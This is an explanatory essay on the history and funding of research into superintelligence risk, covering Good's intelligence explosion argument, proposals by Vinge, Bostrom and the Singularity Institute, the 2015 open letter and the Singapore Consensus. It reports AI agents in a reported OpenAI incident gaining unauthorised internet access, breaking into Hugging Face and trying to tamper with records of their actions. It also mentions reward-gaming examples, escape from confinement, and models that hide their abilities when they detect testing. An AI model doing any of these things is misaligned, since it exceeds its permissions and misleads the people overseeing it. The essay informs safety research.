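# Prioritising research on the risks of radically enhanced human or machine intelligence

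## What are radically enhanced minds, and why might they be dangerous?

A radically enhanced mind is one that thinks far better than any person alive today, whether it runs on computer chips or in an augmented human brain. Since the 1990s a small group of philosophers, computer scientists and writers has argued that such minds could do irreversible harm, and that efforts to prevent it have too little money and too few people. Critics reply that the danger is speculative, or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

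The usual word for a mind at the far end of this range is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community. They manage things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". His definition does not specify what the mind is made of or whether it has any experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined a superintelligence as at least as far above the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse.

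### Routes to superintelligence

The most direct route is artificial intelligence, where people write or train a program and then improve it. Brain emulation, or uploading, would produce a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. An emulation would start out only as clever as its original, and Chalmers points out that copying a brain more faithfully does not make it smarter. The extra intelligence would have to come from faster hardware, many copies working together, or edits to the model.

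Other routes begin with living people and are known as intelligence amplification. Biological enhancement would raise mental ability through genes, drugs or surgery. Brain-computer interfaces would connect the brain to implants that replace or extend some of its functions. Human-computer teams couple a person closely with machines without altering the brain. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) thought this route easier than pure AI. Chalmers suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core will be a first stage at best, because living tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose further limits.

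AI has advanced much further than human enhancement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR figures showing that the horizon of leading models has doubled every four to seven months. For METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The doubling time is more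 reliable than the horizons themselves. When a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where software can mark the answers automatically. Models do worse on tasks that software can't mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. In human enhancement, no drug, implant or genetic method has yet produced a person who out-thinks the ablest unaided humans.

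### Good's argument and its weak link

Much of the concern about superintelligence comes from an argument about what the first such mind would do next. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
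2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines, being better designers again, can improve on themselves in turn, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge reprints the full passage, including this condition. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but the four steps don't depend on it.

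Speed could compound as well. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers themselves run on computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are already close to them.

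Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise in this way. Chalmers answers that the argument needs only a capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming skill, and other capacities that rise along with it. But on this version of the argument, a machine's scientific ability might increase greatly while its wisdom did not.

Step 4 is the weakest. It assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. Diminishing returns could make this assumption false. If a 10% gain in one generation allowed only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement would never get much past 21%, however many generations followed. If every generation gained the full 10%, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting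 point.

It is not unusual for feedback loops to die out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier that slightly sped up research on photocopiers, an effect that fizzled almost at once. Sceptics have a more serious precedent in computing. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose case the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* condenses, draws on evidence that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that an explosion should make each advance cheaper, but that leading AI companies' spending on computing and data grew at least as fast as their models' abilities between 2020 and 2025. That record comes mostly from years when people did the research, so it is weak evidence about what happens once machines do it.

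Economists reduce the dispute to a number, r, the return to research effort. It is the number of times the effective research workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With a fixed stock of computers and people, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But there might be several bottlenecks, since experiments need computing power, training runs take months, data may run short and some tasks may be hard to automate.

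Tadepalli doesn't assume full automation and estimates two returns. The capability return measures how quickly AI takes over research tasks that only humans could do. The efficiency return measures how quickly a fixed stock of computers yields more research on tasks that AI already does. Both must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion, because neither can make up for the other. Many fast but limited assistants would still have to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks, and a very capable system that is too expensive to run would add little to the workforce. Tadepalli's point estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the margins of error are wide enough that both could be below 1, and an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) had earlier estimated roughly even odds. Both forecasts rely on historical rates of improvement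 in software efficiency, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's findings that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up and that there were no strong diminishing returns so far. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the finding as a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion. The doubling of speed rules out the view that scarce computing power would stall the loop straight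 away, though it could still stall later.

Good's intelligence explosion is therefore a serious possibility, but far from certain. The danger does not wholly depend on it, because a superintelligence that took decades to arrive could still have the wrong goals or the wrong owners. An explosion would mainly leave less time to notice such problems and respond.

### Two sources of danger

These writers are most concerned about existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied the term to any threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the harm must be permanent, Bostrom excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would be horrible but which humanity could recover from. A stable worldwide tyranny that never ended would count even if it killed nobody. People have learned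 to manage most dangers by trial and error, but this approach fails for existential catastrophes because humanity could not recover from the first one.

A superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine need not be malicious to do this, only powerful and given a goal that leaves out everything else its developers cared about.

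AI systems already pursue assigned tasks by means that their developers never approved. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. These agents were nowhere near superintelligent, and this incident does not establish how a far more capable system would behave.

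The other source of danger is a mind, or a small group, with recognisably human goals and overwhelming power. In a scenario from Bostrom, uploading comes before human-level AI. One uploaded person works out how to become smarter, uses the added intelligence to become smarter again, and soon far outstrips everyone else. If that person wants to stop others from uploading, nobody can prevent it, and the future comes to reflect one individual's preferences. A few people in control of the first superintelligent machine could gain the same power. Ordinary safeguards might fail because, as Chan and colleagues explain, the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest.

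Fixing misalignment would not remove this danger and could make it worse, since a perfectly obedient machine gives its owners more power than an unreliable one. Augmented people could pose the same danger without any programming mistake, because they would still have human motives such as ambition and rivalry.

### Safety research and capability research

Safety research here means work meant to understand or reduce these dangers. Some of it is technical, such as finding out whether a model is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Some is institutional, such as working out who should control the most capable systems and who should be able to stop them. Capability research is work meant to make minds more able, such as developing a training method that raises a model's mathematics scores or testing a drug to improve memory.

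A fair amount of research advances both safety and capabilities, because a system that does what people want is also more useful. For example, developers train language models on people's ratings of their answers. This makes a model more likely to do what its user meant, which helps with safety, but it also makes the model worth paying for, which brings in money to develop a more capable one. Evaluations can be used to warn the public how far AI has come, but developers can also use them to find which abilities lag. Automating research widens the overlap. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem, and the skills involved in running experiments and interpreting results would be just as useful for capability research. A company can therefore classify the same project as either safety or capability research, so any estimate of what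 the world spends on safety depends partly on how safety research is defined.

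## Who first asked for this research, and what did they propose?

The people who first asked for research on greater-than-human minds did not distinguish safety research from capability research. Vinge saw no way to prevent or contain such minds, so most of the projects he proposed in 1993 would have made people more capable.

### Vinge's projects

Vinge presented his paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It had not arrived by 2005, and four years remain until 2030.

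Vinge doubted that a ban would work. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that people could confine a superintelligence. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time, which is minutes for the jailers. Developers could build rules into the machine, but he thought that rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. People could still influence the starting conditions, though he admitted that the right way to do so might not be obvious.

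This is why he wanted more work on intelligence amplification, which he thought computer scientists were already doing without noticing where it led. An ordinary computer science department could take on many of the projects he proposed. He suggested entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, and combining human intuition with computer power on search problems that researchers usually left to machines alone. He wanted decision-support software to take guidance from its user as well as give it, and office networks to make a group more effective than any of its members. He also wanted portable interfaces for using computers away from a desk. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all these joint tools of people and machines.

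Other projects involved surgery. Engineers would learn how to connect nerves to silicon by working on artificial limbs. A direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Vinge suspected that a high-capacity link would work only if the brain grew up around it, and he proposed starting with animal embryos.

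None of this is research on danger. Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but conceded that he could not show it was. He contributed to safety research mostly by arguing that the subject was urgent and that the obvious remedies would fail.

### The Transhumanist Declaration

Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In 1998 an international group of 22 transhumanists drafted a statement of principles, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Bostrom, a member of the group, told the others in an email that April that the current version would "have to do for now" and that revisions would follow (Bostrom, 1998, *Transhumanist Declaration*). The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which has affirmed the document since its founding, dates the present eight-point version to 2009,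 when the World Transhumanist Association took the name Humanity+.

Two of the eight points concern research. Point 4 is that "research effort needs to be invested" in understanding what technology may do to humanity, with forums where people can discuss how to reduce the risks and speed up the benefits. Point 5 lists, without ranking them, four urgent priorities that should be "heavily funded": reducing existential risks, preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom.

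They do not single out intelligence as a source of danger either. Point 3 attributes serious risks to the misuse of new technologies in general. Point 7 mentions artificial minds as beings whose well-being transhumanists want to protect.

The 2009 wording is poor evidence of what the authors asked for in 1998. Bostrom's paper defining existential risk appeared only in 2002, so the sentence about heavy funding for reducing such risks was probably added in a revision. The Declaration does show that an organised movement wanted money for the problem by 2009 at the latest. It includes no estimate of the amount and no description of how a researcher would use it.

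### Bostrom's recommendations

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and wrote that the subject would merit very serious attention even at about 1%. He listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and somebody switching off a computer simulation that we may be living in.

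His first recommendation was research, which he thought almost nobody was doing. He wanted detailed studies of particular risks and general work on the ethics, methods and policy of dealing with them. He also wanted enough public awareness for a constructive political debate.

The second proposal was an international framework for sharing the cost. Reducing existential risk is a global public good: everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so each country is tempted to let others pay. There are also some risks that no country can control alone. If most states outlawed a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few unscrupulous ones developed it anyway, the laws would achieve little.

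Bostrom also argued that if one state refuses to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, other states should first press that state to join them, then threaten it, and as a last resort use force, even if it has attacked nobody. He wanted people to debate this in advance, because democracies act slowly without public support and the first visible demonstration of the danger might kill everyone.

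Bostrom's most influential idea was differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. He thought nobody could permanently stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, but that governments and funders could influence the order in which technologies arrived, for example by paying for vaccines and sensors and delaying work on biological weapons.

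Bostrom applied this idea to superintelligence by placing it among the technologies to hurry along. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which other inventions were dangerous and defences against them did not yet exist. He allowed one exception, which was that it might be important to reach superintelligence through uploading instead of AI, in which case it could be useful to develop nanotechnology first. The argument works only if the dangers of superintelligence are about the same whenever it arrives. If safety research needs time, an early arrival leaves less of it, and Bostrom's recommendation did not take this into account.

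He also recommended cheap measures against lesser risks, such as tracking asteroids and having outside scientists review hazardous physics experiments before they start. His rule of thumb for setting priorities, "Maxipok", was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action rules out extinction, so the worst case is always the same, and someone following maximin should do whatever would be most enjoyable if the world were about to end.

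### The Singularity Institute

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first the institute aimed to build advanced AI, which it later warned against. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, its mission was to create a safe system because of the enormous good that one could do. Yudkowsky knew that the first self-improving machine might gain nearly absolute power, but he believed that people could control it if they made it "Friendly", meaning generally benevolent towards humanity.

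Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as the answer to whose idea of benevolence the machine should follow. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Burden points out that Yudkowsky never settled how much agreement would be enough, and treats the idea as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint.

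The institute later gave up trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to making it safe. Burden cannot date the change exactly, though Yudkowsky has said that most of his work from before 2002 is obsolete. The change was complete by 2010, when Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues set out four research programmes in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They admitted that the institute was too small to carry out the programmes and hoped to "seed" them for academics elsewhere to take over. They expected it to become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer, so they favoured starting with work whose benefits would compound. Like Vinge, they thought that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce.

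Under the first programme, Friendly AI, theoretical computer scientists would look for designs that could rewrite their own code and still keep the same goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell from its code whether it would win a match, but an inspector might find that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. Similarly, people might be able to guarantee what a machine was trying to do, but not that it would succeed. A self-improving machine might make a million successive changes to its code, and none could be allowed to go catastrophically wrong.

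Early advocates of this research were fairly optimistic that a machine would keep its goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die. A machine should likewise preserve most goals, provided it can foresee what a change to its code will do. Choosing the right goal was the hard part. Human values are too complicated to write down as a list of rules, so the machine might have to learn them by watching people and asking them questions. Those values should also be able to change, since an AI with the fixed values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Researchers had a few toy models to start from, such as the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that makes provably optimal improvements to itself under certain assumptions.

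The second programme was about brain emulation. Neuroscientists would study whether they could emulate particular people whose motives were known. Evolutionary theorists would look for ways to stop dangerous traits from spreading among emulations, and social scientists would work out a legal framework for the copies. This route is attractive because an emulation starts with human values, which avoids the hardest step in Friendly AI. But it also brings in the human motives that worried Vinge.

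In the third programme, researchers would use game theory, economics and computer security to model how AI might grow and go wrong. Scientists and funders could use good models to see where their effort would do the most good. The fourth programme covered the institutions that have to act on the results. It included research on the biases that distort thinking about catastrophes, on forecasting and combining expert opinions, and on international cooperation. Without such cooperation, the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win an AI arms race.

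The paper proposes four programmes but gives no budget or timetable for any of them. Its authors invited readers to send them cost-benefit analyses.

### Legg's thesis

One early appeal came from a machine intelligence researcher. Legg's (2008) doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is mostly about the mathematics of AIXI, an ideal agent that, with unlimited computing power, would learn to behave optimally wherever a general agent could. In the last pages of the discussion, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea.

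Legg could not say which approach to machine intelligence would succeed, but he thought it was not obvious that they would all fail. He argued that if the effects would be profound, even a small probability of success in the foreseeable future made it prudent to prepare. He thought preparation had to start early because moral and social thinking is slow. People argued for centuries about racial and gender equality, and in many places they still do. If researchers waited until intelligent machines looked imminent, they would have no time to think the issues through.

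Legg was asking this of his own profession, which he thought generally avoided the subject. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the "premier organisation" in the area, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. His one concrete suggestion was that researchers might use the theory of AIXI to study the safety of intelligent machines, as doctoral student Nick Hay was already trying to do.

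Legg's thesis contains no research programme, and is of interest mainly because he later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. He had concluded that the danger deserved serious work at once, but not that people should stop building the machines.

### The open letter of 2015

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied AI and other large questions about humanity's prospects until it closed in 2024. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Burden thinks the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The book's influence is hard to separate from that of the technology, because neural networks had been improving rapidly since 2012.

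The demand reached mainstream AI research in January 2015. CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, traces this to a private conference that the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) organised with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. An open letter followed, which Galef announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories that day. The letter's own page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now counts over 11,000.

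Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, as did Legg and his two co-founders at DeepMind. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had done much to develop modern neural networks, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook.

The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that AI systems do what people want. This was a much milder request than Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence or extinction. Some signatories, such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought the press was exaggerating the danger. The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers wanted safety research in a broad sense, but weak evidence that they shared Vinge's and Bostrom's fears.

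The more ambitious requests are in the research agenda that went with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided it into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term half covers unemployment, the legal liability of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, as well as four technical questions:

- Verification: did the developers build the system right?
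- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can they keep unauthorised people from manipulating it?
- Control: if they got it wrong, can they still fix it once it is running?

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. To verify a system, engineers prove that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will meet certain requirements. A correct proof can still fail to protect anybody, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be the wrong ones. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again and again, so the requirement should have been a clean floor.

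The long-term half is about systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues compared a modest investment in safety research to home insurance, which makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. They did not argue that such systems were likely, only that few people should be confident that the chance was negligible. As an example, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote proves little, because confident dismissals that turned out to be right are less memorable. The insurance argument does not depend on the anecdote, but it justifies spending only a modest sum.

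One of the agenda's long-term problems, how to verify a system that modifies or improves itself many times in succession, came almost directly from the Singularity Institute's first programme. The institute was a small nonprofit that had worried about the problem five years earlier, and thousands of people endorsed the agenda that now included it. A machine might try to prove that its successor will reason correctly before handing over to it. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove this in the obvious way about another system that works much as it does, unless the first system is inconsistent.

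### The Singapore Consensus

Ten years later, governments and AI companies were helping to write the lists of research priorities. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Chinese universities and laboratories, and several governments' AI safety institutes. Someone from the Singularity Institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also attended. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorted the research the participants agreed on into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does it. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary.

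Song and colleagues wanted faster investment because commercial competition was driving capabilities ahead of the science of safety. Competitors had a reason to cooperate on some of this work, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety, because an accident at one company hurts them all. Song and colleagues left out policy research, although they called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. They listed loss of control as something to assess, alongside more ordinary problems such as the effects of AI on jobs and privacy. In their glossary, they credit Legg, Bostrom and Mark Gubrud for the original definitions of "intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence" that they use.

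A second meeting followed in May 2026. By then misuse and malfunctions had become common enough that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures that prevention misses. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part. Some of their priorities would have sounded like science fiction in 2002. They want tests that still work when a model can detect the testing and may hide its abilities, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

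### What became of the early proposals

Researchers still study the question behind the Singularity Institute's first programme, but they have largely stopped using its method. In 2010 the institute hoped to identify a program's goals by inspecting its code. Developers now train AI models on data, and nobody can simply read a model's goals from the result. Burden describes a move after 2014 from largely theoretical work towards experiments. Both Singapore documents still include verification, but most of the work they call for is testing, training and monitoring. The third programme, on models of risk, continues as risk assessment.

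Bostrom's idea of differential technological development has had more influence than his framework for sharing costs between countries. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to software, asking for AI tools that favour defenders over attackers in computer security and for faster repair of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Singapore meetings produced agreement on what to study, but no country has to pay for any of it. Bengio and colleagues also write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. More research alone would not have prevented those incidents, because the companies lacked the incentive to use what was already known.

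Later documents mostly omit the proposals about human minds. Neither Singapore document has a section on brain emulation, and Song and colleagues define AI as "non-biological intelligence", which excludes augmented people. Companies built the portable computers Vinge proposed and extended the Internet for commercial reasons, and probably few of the engineers thought of the work as a path to superintelligence.

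Opinion on bans has also shifted. Vinge and the Singularity Institute both thought prohibition would fail. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked only for research ten years earlier, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call. The Singularity Institute's successor has similarly moved away from research.

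### Was the concern a way to promote transhumanism?

Some critics hold that talk of catastrophe served the transhumanist cause by making superintelligence sound inevitable and giving its enthusiasts a reason to be in charge of it. The early documents offer some support for this view. *Transhumanist Values*, an essay on Bostrom's website, lists creating superintelligent machines among the themes of transhumanism. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, and the Singularity Institute began by trying to build it.

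Bostrom's definition of existential risk also reflects transhumanist values. It includes "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity permanently fails to develop into posthumanity. By that standard, a world of healthy, contented people who had permanently renounced radical enhancement would count as an existential disaster, though many people would consider it a success.

The usual reply is that an argument's origin does not settle whether it is true, so Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines has to be judged on its steps. The concern also spread beyond believers in a coming singularity. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and, as Burden recounts, compared their belief to belief in the Rapture. Yet Legg names Rees among the prominent people who had warned about advanced AI, and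 Rees signed the 2015 letter.

The reply is correct, but the origin of a claim still matters when people have to take it on trust. Bostrom's figure of 25% is his own subjective judgement, and an outsider may reasonably discount it because of his enthusiasms. His definition is easier to correct, because someone who doesn't want a posthuman future can remove the crunches from his list and still be left with extinction and permanent tyranny.

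## How neglected was the research, and is it still?

When Bostrom called for more research in 2002, he knew that academics say this about every field. He insisted that this time it was true, claiming without figures that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for "dung beetle", "Star Trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Human extinction returned the fewest results. Another version of the comparison used snowboarding instead of Star Trek, and Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called it "pointless criticism of other legitimate avenues of research". The magazine's writer added that if a topic exists, somebody will spend a lifetime asking questions about it.

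### What a count of papers can show

Bostrom used the beetles only for comparison, so their defenders missed his point. But a search for a phrase finds only the papers that use it. A study of nuclear war or engineered viruses may never mention "human extinction", and Bostrom admitted in a note that a great deal of academic work bears on individual risks. He also did not count papers on superintelligence separately.

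*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) describes a recount on Google Scholar, using papers from 2018 onwards. Dung beetles had 1,830 results and "human extinction" had 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the second figure to 940, and adding natural threats such as supervolcanoes raised it to 1,180. Leaving out entries that were only citations cut the dung beetle count to 1,080, which put extinction ahead. But in a sample of the papers, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with human extinction.

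A count like this gives a rough idea of how many academics publish under a label, but it misses most work by governments and companies and doesn't show why a number is low. A student can study dung beetles by setting traps in a nearby park, whereas in 2019 hardly any courses taught human extinction and few people had written down its open questions. Bostrom similarly thought that the biggest risks didn't suit any discipline's usual methods and that many of the key concepts were new. He also blamed a lack of motivation, since most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay for the work. A funder should treat a subject that is hard to study differently from one that people have overlooked, even though both may produce equally few papers.

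### The field in 2015

The early figures for money and staff are more useful because the whole field was small enough to list. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a short overview by a charity evaluator, found one large donation, $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute. The institute would pass the money on to researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and a couple of newer organisations also worked on the problem. Even if researchers had spent all of Musk's gift in one year, total spending would have been about $12 million.

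GiveWell had the impression that philanthropists were paying little attention to the risks. It thought mainstream computer scientists had also given them limited attention, at least until that January's open letter. Someone who was around at the time later guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI.

### How many people work on it now?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) contains the most detailed headcount. It gives full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

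| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

McAleese listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess for each. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. His estimates leave out company staff who work on safety only some of the time.

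These counts are probably too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, thought dozens of organisations were missing. A third noticed that McAleese had raised the estimates for earlier years since the 2022 count, and suggested the latest figure of 600 technical researchers might likewise need to rise by 50% to 100%, to between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a higher estimate of "a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI. 80,000 Hours recommends careers in this field, so it has some interest in showing that more people are needed, but its estimate supports that case the least.

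### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Researchers also need computing power, because much current safety work involves training and testing large models. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to 20%. There was also no agreed way to calculate the 20%. The team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had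 left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

The New Yorker investigated OpenAI in 2026 and put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. When the magazine asked to speak to people working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Fortune's sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but its findings are consistent with The New Yorker's.

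These reports concern one team, and OpenAI had other people working on safety. They are still a good reason not to treat a company's announcement as a measure of what it devotes to safety. The promise also allowed safety's share of OpenAI's chips to shrink over time, because the 20% applied only to those it had secured by mid-2023.

### How much money is there?

Philanthropic funding has grown much faster than the number of people working in the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and may give in 2026. Manifund is a funding platform and appears in its own list.

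| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
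| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

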